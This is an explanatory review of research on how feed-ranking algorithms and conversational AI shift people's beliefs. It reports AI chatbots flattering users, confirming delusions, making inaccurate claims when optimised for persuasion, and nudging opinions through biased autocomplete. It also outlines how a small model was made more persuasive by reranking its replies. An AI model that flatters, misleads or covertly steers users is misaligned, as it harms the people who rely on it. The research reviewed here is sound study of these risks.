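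With a fixed audience, a model would settle at ηf/(η + λ). The main simulation uses 0.05 for η and 0.01 for λ, so the model would settle 83% of the way from neutral to its audience's average. If the developer raised λ to 0.05, it would settle halfway. But the audience changes with the model. A model that starts slightly to the right attracts more right-leaning users, whose feedback moves it further right, which attracts still more. The researchers call this the centrifugal alignment spiral. Small initial differences between models grew large, and the models mostly kept their original left-to-right order. The spiral largely disappeared when every model received the same pooled feedback.

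The effect also disappears if users care too little about a model's politics, or if the developer pulls the models back strongly enough. The main simulation sets users' sensitivity to politics near the top of the range that the human experiment supports. Across that range, the differences between models can grow or shrink, depending on how far apart people perceive the models to be. The researchers have not tested whether real people would notice the differences this training creates and choose a model because of them.

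The simulated users' politics never change, so the models drift apart only because users choose and rate them. The simulation leaves out the step that would complete the feedback loop, in which a model also draws its users towards its own position.

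## What ranked feeds do to their users' views

Social media is one of the easier places to test whether a system draws people towards particular views, because researchers can change the order of the posts someone sees for a few weeks and then ask about their politics. Teams have done this on X (formerly Twitter), Facebook, Instagram and Reddit. Some changes shifted people's opinions or feelings a little, while others had no detectable effect. The result seems to depend on what the researchers changed and which kind of feed the participants had used before.

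### How a feed chooses its posts

A chronological feed shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. In a ranked feed, an algorithm chooses and orders the posts in roughly five steps.

1. The system gathers candidate posts, often including some from accounts the person does not follow.
2. It predicts how likely the person is to react to each candidate in various ways. In April 2023 Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.
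3. It combines the predictions into a single score for each post.
4. It puts the posts in order of score, with some adjustments. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also tries to keep a mix of content, so that people are less likely to see several posts from the same group.
5. It records what the person does and uses that record for later predictions.

In its simplest form, the score is a weighted sum:

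score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is the weight the company gives that reaction. Weights can be negative. On X, for example, mutes and blocks count against a post, according to Social Media Today.

The following example, with invented numbers, compares a friend's holiday photo with a stranger's insult aimed at the other political party.

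| Reaction | Weight | Friend's photo | Stranger's insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 10% | 5% |
| Reply | 10 | 1% | 3% |
| Mute or block | −20 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Score | | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The formula ranks the insult first because it draws more replies, even though the person is half as likely to like it and five times as likely to mute or block its author. An angry reply counts the same as a friendly one. Nobody at the company intended to promote insults, but whoever decided that replies were valuable, perhaps because a social network should encourage conversation, did not consider which kinds of post get the most replies.

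Something like this seems to have happened at X. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirming that the algorithm had once favoured replies. He called the reply predictor the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, which is posts meant to provoke angry reactions. He said X had recently multiplied the predictor's influence by 15 for friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the example, the same change would raise the score of the friend's photo from 0.18 to 1.58. The size of the improvement is Bier's own claim, but his account suggests that changing one weight can greatly affect what people see.

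Companies use other signals besides engagement to rank posts. Meta also surveys people about whether a post was worth their time, and ranks posts lower if it predicts they are problematic. But few users answer surveys, while the app records what every user looks at.

Ranking also affects what people post. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that users adapt what they express towards whatever gets high engagement, which reinforces hostility between groups. If someone's measured post gets five likes and their outraged one gets 200, they have a reason to write another outraged post, which can then appear in other people's feeds. The paper is theoretical and relies on other researchers' work for this point.

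She also describes an older experiment, MusicLab, which shows how much a ranking can amplify a few early reactions. Participants evaluated songs by unknown artists, and the site ranked the songs by earlier downloads. Songs that did well at the start became more visible and so gained more downloads. A few came to dominate, but a song's popularity varied widely between identical versions of the site. Its quality, as measured in a control group, did not predict its success well.

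### What Twitter's ranking favoured

Hostile posts tend to get more engagement, but this could be because people choose to follow hostile accounts. Milli and colleagues designed an audit to separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of those choices. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, in random order.

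The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary. A rise of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group to above about 54% of it. The ranked tweets were more partisan than the chronological ones and more hostile to their authors' political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets, the biggest difference was in how angry the authors sounded (0.75). Readers felt worse about their political opponents after the ranked tweets (0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08).

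The researchers had expected the ranked timeline to make people happier and less angry, because they assumed Twitter wanted users to come back. The timeline did make people happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Participants also said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. They slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked timeline's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than the chronological timeline's. Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranked timeline kept people on the site longer, so time on the site was a poor sign of whether people wanted the political tweets it showed them.

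One remedy would be to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by choosing the ten tweets each person had rated highest from the 20 or so they had seen. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's timeline, but almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranking. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side.

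The simulation selected from only 20 tweets, so it could not show what a platform might find among millions of posts. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. And the audit measured how people felt immediately after reading a tweet, when a survey had just asked them about it, so any irritation at the other party may have faded within hours.

### Switching the algorithm off

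To find out whether a feed has a lasting effect, researchers have to change it for a while and then survey people about their views in general. Meta and a group of independent academics did this during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes how they moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one.

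These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Yet the researchers detected no significant effect on their political attitudes or on affective polarisation (dislike of people who support the opposing party).

Two other experiments in the same project had similar results, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*. One reduced the number of reshared posts, and the other reduced posts from people and pages that shared the user's politics. Neither changed political attitudes. Garcia (2023) concluded in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* that the project showed the limits of trying to depolarise people by changing their news feeds.

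This is good evidence that removing the algorithm for a few months has little effect on people who are used to it. It is weaker evidence about how the algorithm had already affected them, since everyone in the chronological group had previously used the ranked feed.

### Switching the algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of moving users onto a ranked feed and of moving them off one. In 2023 X let its users choose between a ranked feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. That summer the researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about three quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one. Within each of these groups, the researchers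 compared the people who had to switch feeds with those who didn't.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritising issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points (not significant) |
| Calling the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points (not significant) |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points (not significant) |
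| Index of all the political attitudes | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | No significant change |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | No significant change | No significant change |

The first three rows are in percentage points. Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. A small sample does not explain the second result, because three times as many people began on the ranked feed as began without it.

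People's party loyalties and their feelings about the two parties did not change in either direction. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these are rigid over short periods, whereas opinions about current events change more easily. Someone can come to think that prosecutors are treating Trump unfairly without changing party or disliking Democrats more.

The content of the ranked feed is part of the explanation. The researchers used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting. Ranked posts had nearly five times as many likes on average. News organisations accounted for 11% of posts in the ranked feed and 27% in the chronological one, while political activists accounted for 27% and 22%. The algorithm promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones, but only by about two percentage points.

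Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasted because of the accounts people followed. Among those who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of the people who switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The chronological feeds of those who switched would also have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. So someone who discovers an activist through the ranked feed and follows her will keep seeing her posts after switching to the chronological feed. People who had used the ranked feed for years would already have followed such accounts, and they did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed when they switched it off.

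This explanation fits the data well, but the experiment does not prove it. No participant switched the algorithm on and later off again, so the evidence that the effect persists comes from comparing different people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news than the others. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but the groups may also have differed in ways they could not measure, such as a desire for control. The figures on followed accounts come from only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed.

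Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) collected comments from four outside researchers, who all praised the study's methods. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, cautioned against reading it as evidence that the algorithm has an ideology. He thinks the algorithm promotes whatever is most engaging, which on X in 2023 happened to be conservative content, and that it might favour other politics elsewhere. This is plausible, since the ranked posts had many more likes. But the experiment compared two feeds from the outside, so it cannot rule out that X's owners wanted the algorithm to lean to the right.

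Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid pointed out that the participants already used X often, so the study doesn't show how the algorithm would affect a newcomer. She and Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism at the University of Navarra, noted that the longer-term effects are unknown. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved, but Gauthier and colleagues had too few participants to test this reliably. If that is right, the algorithm mostly pushed people further in a direction they already leaned.

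### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed differs from a ranked one in many ways. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed only the position of hostile political posts. It ran for ten days on X during the 2024 presidential campaign, with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans.

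Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model as it loaded. The model checked each political post for eight features, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to any cooperation between the parties, and flagged posts with at least four. The extension changed nothing for three days, then pushed flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and added extra ones for others. Each of these groups had its own control group with an unaltered feed. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News in *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power* that the team removed no posts because it wanted to avoid concerns about censorship.

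Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw less hostility felt more than two points warmer than their control group, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans.

The team's earlier preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), puts the changes at 2.11 points warmer and 2.48 colder, though each could plausibly be as small as almost zero or as large as four to five points. The effects were about the same size even though the first treatment cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the second raised it by only 23%. The added posts may have been more hostile than usual, or the estimates may be imprecise. Anger while scrolling fell by about five points on a 100-point scale under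 the first treatment and rose by about as much under the second, but the survey at the end found no significant difference in emotions.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the two-point change to about three years of rising polarisation in the United States. This makes the effect sound bigger than it is, because polarisation rises by less than a point a year. The experiment included only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and hostile posts made up about a tenth of what they saw. People who use X to follow football would presumably have changed less. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the change lasted.

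The study's preprint found no significant change in how much people used X. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports that in the published version, people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on the site and saw and liked fewer posts, though they reacted to a slightly higher share of what they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports the drop in time and likes. A company that chose whichever feed kept people on the site longest would have rejected the less hostile one.

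### Five alternative feeds

A larger experiment suggests this conflict is not inevitable. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues invited researchers to propose better ranking algorithms. They chose three entries, added two of their own, and tested all five on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. The study included 9,386 Americans and ran for six months around the 2024 election.

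Two of the algorithms promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of them also demoted insults and outrage. The third recommended posts that defied stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties' supporters would value, and the fifth added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

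Taken together, the algorithms reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. Each of the five algorithms had an estimated effect in this direction, but only two of the effects were statistically significant individually, those of the news feed and the algorithm that both promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage.

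The effect is small and the evidence for it is modest. The researchers chose ten main outcomes in advance, and testing ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold gives about a 40% chance of at least one false positive even if nothing changed. They found no effect on support for political violence, empathy with the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news. However, the browser extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feed on their phones, which probably diluted the effect.

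Time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and time on Reddit by 12, but time on X rose by 19. If X was trying to maximise time spent there, its ranking had evidently not done so for these users. However, participants in the treatment groups reported slightly worse experiences on social media. The news feed was among the worst for this, but among the best at reducing polarisation. Stray and colleagues suggest that experiences were worse because bad news is unpleasant to read, or because the added posts displaced things people valued.

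### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Earlier feed | New feed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranked | Chronological | No detectable effect on attitudes or polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | Ranked | Chronological | No significant effect on attitudes or polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | Chronological | Ranked | More conservative opinions, same polarisation |
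| Piccardi and colleagues, X, 2024 | Ranked | Ranked, with hostile posts moved | Feelings towards the other party changed by about two points |
| Stray and colleagues, three platforms, 2024–25 | Ranked | Five alternative rankings | Gap in feelings between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 points |

The two experiments that switched an algorithm off had consistent results, and nobody in 2020 tested switching one on. The Facebook and Instagram results therefore don't contradict the finding that X's algorithm moved opinions. If Gauthier and colleagues are right about followed accounts, a platform could influence its users for years and still find no effect when it switched the algorithm off.

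Studies in which people stop using a platform altogether offer some support for this. Deactivating also cuts people off from the accounts they follow, so it should have effects that a chronological feed does not. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. In a 2020 experiment, leaving it seemed to reduce support for Trump, although that result did not meet the researchers' own threshold for statistical significance.

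Affective polarisation changed only in the experiments that deliberately altered how much hostile or constructive material people saw. Switching to a chronological feed is much less targeted. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content, and these changes may have offset each other.

Results also depend on what a study asks. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranked tweets made people feel worse about their political opponents than chronological ones did. Gauthier and colleagues compared the same two kinds of feed a few months later and found no effect on affective polarisation after seven weeks. Both findings can be true if the irritation a tweet causes soon fades. The platform had also changed hands only months before, and a ranking algorithm can change at any time without outsiders knowing. Beckwith quotes the political scientists Jennifer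 Allen and Joshua Tucker, who warn, "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok".

All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand volunteers while everyone else's stayed the same. If a platform changed its ranking for everybody, journalists, politicians and ordinary users would get different rewards for what they post. Stray and colleagues expect this to make a constructive ranking more effective than it was in their experiment. That seems likely, although people who make a living from outrage would also look for ways around it. Any comparison with a chronological feed has the same limitation, because the posts in that feed come from people who have already learned what the ranked feed rewards.

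## What talking with AI does to beliefs and decisions

A chatbot writes its own text, whereas a feed can only arrange posts that people have already written. If someone objects that a policy would cost too much, the chatbot can address the cost in its next message. It can also ask what the person does for a living and use the answer a minute later or, if the product has memory, a month later.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had some people discuss a political issue with a language model and others read a persuasive 200-word message by the same model. The conversation changed opinions 41% more than the message with GPT-4o, and 52% more with GPT-4.5. Part of this difference may be due to length, because the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and could include far more argument than 200 words.

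Giving chatbots information about the person increased their persuasiveness much less than many commentators had feared. The researchers gave some models the person's initial views and the reasons for them, and trained others on data that included people's age, gender and party. This personalisation added an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and no version added more than one point. People reveal a good deal about their views when they argue with a chatbot, so even the models without a profile had some information to use. None of these chatbots had months of earlier conversations with its user, however, so the effect of a long memory on persuasion is still unknown.

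### What makes a model persuasive

In the main experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. The researchers used 19 models and 707 issues. With the average set-up, agreement ended 9.4 points higher than in a control group that had no such conversation.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, and each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them added about 1.6 points. The later stages of training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points.

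The researchers also optimised directly for persuasion by training a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would change opinion most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without the help of a large AI company.

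The most persuasive of eight rhetorical strategies was giving a lot of facts and evidence. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the listener's moral values shifted opinions less than that instruction alone.

Models became less accurate when they used facts to persuade. Across all the set-ups, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 points. It made 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The average set-up made 5.6 claims, and 16% were inaccurate. A listener would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate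 claims from the most persuasive combination, compared with about one from the average set-up.

The errors do not seem to be the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but did not change more minds. Perhaps a model that has to produce many factual claims quickly starts to run out of accurate ones. The danger for a designer is that persuasiveness and accuracy are scored separately, if accuracy is scored at all. The second model judged replies only by how far they would move opinions, and using it made the open models more persuasive and slightly less accurate. A company that tuned a sales assistant in the same way would see the gain in persuasiveness but miss the loss of accuracy unless it also checked the facts.

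A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

If persuasion depends on supplying many facts quickly, AI should out-persuade even very skilled people, because they type more slowly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

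The human experts were competitive debaters and professional canvassers. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and half had held at least 10,000 canvassing conversations.

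| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

These shifts are relative to the effect of chatting with an AI about something non-political. No individual persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI average once the researchers allowed for chance.

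The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool. It showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, and showed them what the AI would have written at any point. The coached debaters made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness did not rise significantly, and they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

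When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. Under these limits, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The claims themselves probably caused these differences, but this is not certain, because these are correlations between group averages and the slowed AI differed in other ways too (for instance, people felt less understood by it). It is fairly clear that listeners did not filter out inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation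 (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

The rules of the chat favored fast writers, because human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. A friend or a family doctor might do better, especially face to face.

The last experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to a canvasser raised donations by an average of 7 pence per person, and talking to the AI raised them by 21 pence.

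Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their opinions again. The AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, people who had talked to the AI about the charity gave no more of a new bonus than people who hadn't. A single conversation evidently has little effect after most of a year, but people who use a chatbot may have hundreds of conversations in that time, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated persuasion add up.

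### When the chatbot is right

Fact-heavy conversation can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that dialogues with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted through two months of follow-up. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this as earlier evidence that supplying information is a highly effective way to persuade. An AI's ability to answer particular objections ought to help here, because people who think a moon landing was faked often have a specific photograph or shadow in mind that a general leaflet may not cover.

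However, Costello and others found in a 2026 preprint that language models can also effectively convince people to adopt conspiracy theories. The benefit in the first case came from what the researchers told the model to argue for, and another operator could tell it to argue for something else.

Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that talking with an AI increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet themselves did.

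The effect of AI persuasion also depends on what it replaces. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less so. Much political campaigning is already selective or misleading. Someone who talks to an accurate chatbot instead of reading a misleading leaflet will probably end up better informed, even if the chatbot is trying to persuade them.

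### Suggestions that nobody asked for

Unlike a chatbot that openly argues with people, a writing assistant that finishes their sentences can influence them while they think they are expressing themselves. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an assistant that was biased for or against social media. Their paragraphs took the assistant's side twice as often as those of people who wrote alone, and significantly more of them reported sharing its opinion.

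Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) followed this up with two more experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people with felony convictions. In a survey after the task, participants' answers had again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants had not noticed that its suggestions were biased. *Science Advances* published the final version of the paper in March 2026, according to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*.

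Biased autocomplete suggestions shifted opinions by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. That is about an eighth of the scale's range, close to the shift a persuasive chatbot produced in several minutes of open argument. The comparison is rough because the questions and scales were different, and the half-point figure comes from a news summary.

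dig.watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. The suggestions also changed people's views more than ready-made arguments for the same position did. The researchers' explanation is that people who accept a suggestion have, in effect, written the opinion themselves, and psychologists have long known that stating a view can make a person believe it. This explanation is incomplete if, as Particle.news also reports, people's views shifted even when they did not accept the suggested text. Reading half a sentence while deciding what to say may be enough to shift them.

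The researchers deliberately biased the assistant and measured opinions right after the task, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts or how biased commercial assistants are. But such a bias would be easy to overlook, because a developer would normally check whether suggestions are fluent and accepted by users, and a biased suggestion can be both.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Chatbots can also influence people by agreeing with them, which they often do, partly because of how developers train them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with people who had answered the same requests for advice. The models endorsed what the user had done, or planned to do, 49% more often. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether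 they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of live chat. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, repair the situation or change their behaviour.

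| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people whose AI supported them with people whose AI criticised them. In the live chat, they amount to about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Neither a friendly tone nor believing that a human had written the reply changed these effects. Labelling flattery as AI-written therefore seems to offer little protection, much like the warnings about biased suggestions.

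One possible reason for the effect is that the supportive AI's replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's view of the quarrel.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of ordinary flattery. Cheng and colleagues explain in their 2025 preprint that the supportive chatbot in the live experiment had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", while the critical one had instructions to treat them as the opposite. The experiment had no group that received balanced advice and no group that received none. Some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves, and it is impossible to tell how much. Such an effect would also be encouraging, because it would mean that a chatbot that disagrees can make people more willing to apologise. Whether they should apologise depends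 on who was at fault, which nobody knew in the live experiment.

Participants preferred the chatbot that supported them. In the live experiment, they rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it 8–9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to this stated intention to use it again. The researchers did not follow up to see whether participants came back, relied on the chatbot more, or made up with the person they had quarrelled with.

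### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Experiments can't show how often people hand their judgement to a chatbot in ordinary life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude is a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models screen and classify the conversations, and then worked from summaries of groups of similar ones.

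The researchers looked for three ways a conversation might leave someone less able to run their own life. They graded the potential for each harm from none to severe, then searched for signs that it had occurred.

| Type of harm | A severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it had occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
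| Distorted value judgements | The user leaves moral questions to the chatbot as a matter of course | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user has the chatbot make decisions in many parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also varied widely by topic. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and about 5% for health and wellness. It was under 1% for software development, the largest category, which made up about 40% of conversations. A company that tested its chatbot on a typical sample of conversations would therefore spend much of its effort where there was little risk.

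Chatbots most often distorted users' beliefs by confirming what they already thought, and rarely by making things up. Some users asked whether a partner was manipulating them, and the chatbot called the partner toxic or abusive after hearing only one side. Others asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and how many hours to wait before sending them. In about 50 cases in one group, people sent messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

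Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Ratings were well below average where people had acted on the chatbot's words and there were signs of harm, but above average where people had adopted a false belief. Users who still held a false belief had no reason to give the conversation a thumbs-down, unlike users who regretted sending a message. A developer who relied on ratings to find problems would therefore tend to miss conversations that led users to false beliefs.

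Among the same rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June. The researchers could not find out why. New models came out around that time, but users may also have become more open about their troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The percentages are estimates from an imperfect classifier. It came within one grade of a human's judgement in over 95% of test cases, but that is a loose standard on a four-grade scale. Severe cases are rare, so even small errors matter. If the classifier wrongly marked 1 in 2,000 conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The study probably missed some cases too, because the researchers saw each conversation separately and would not have known about anyone who came to regret a decision but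 never told Claude. Other companies' chatbots have different users and behave differently, so their rates could be higher or lower.

### Delusions

The most alarming conversations in this collection were with people who believed they were being persecuted or had a divine mission. The chatbot responded with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and treated a technical glitch or a coincidence as evidence of a plot. The user then described a larger plot. Some users ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money, and most of them kept their beliefs.

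Clinicians and researchers have suggested that chatbots can cause or worsen delusions in this way. Sharma and colleagues cite work by Østergaard and others that links long conversations with AI to delusional beliefs and later harm. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Moore and others of chats with people who had suffered bad outcomes. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of messages, and often encouraged violence when users had violent thoughts.

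The theory is plausible. A person who doubts a suspicion can usually find a friend who doubts it too, and an agreeable chatbot may remove that check. But neither case reports nor chats like these can establish that the chatbot was the cause. Moore and others studied people because things had gone badly for them, so no one can tell from their chats how many others received the same flattery and came to no harm. The illness may also come first. Someone becoming ill may stop sleeping, withdraw from friends and spend the night typing to a chatbot, and the transcript would look much the same. Jaswant Singh Chail, for example, had planned his attack on the Queen before he opened the app that encouraged him.

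The experiments offer only indirect support. They show that a model can talk ordinary people into a conspiracy theory when instructed to, and that a supportive chatbot leaves people surer of themselves than a critical one. A clinical delusion is much more rigid than a changed answer on a survey, and researchers could not ethically assign people at risk of psychosis to a chatbot that agrees with everything. Agreement plausibly makes some delusions worse, but no one knows how often it does so, or whether it ever starts one in a person who would otherwise have stayed well.

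### Do ordinary users pay as much attention?

Most participants in these experiments took part for the money. A paid participant may read every message in a debate about housing policy that an ordinary user would skim or close. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the long text conversations in their 2026 study, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. They also note that people differ far more in how many messages reach them than in how strongly each message affects them.

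This could greatly reduce the overall effect. If one voter in 50 had such a conversation and it moved their opinion by 12.9 points, the average shift across all voters would be about a quarter of a point at first. It would be less than a twentieth of a point some months later if the effect faded as it did in the experiment. A quarter of a point may still matter in a close vote, but it would not amount to mass persuasion.

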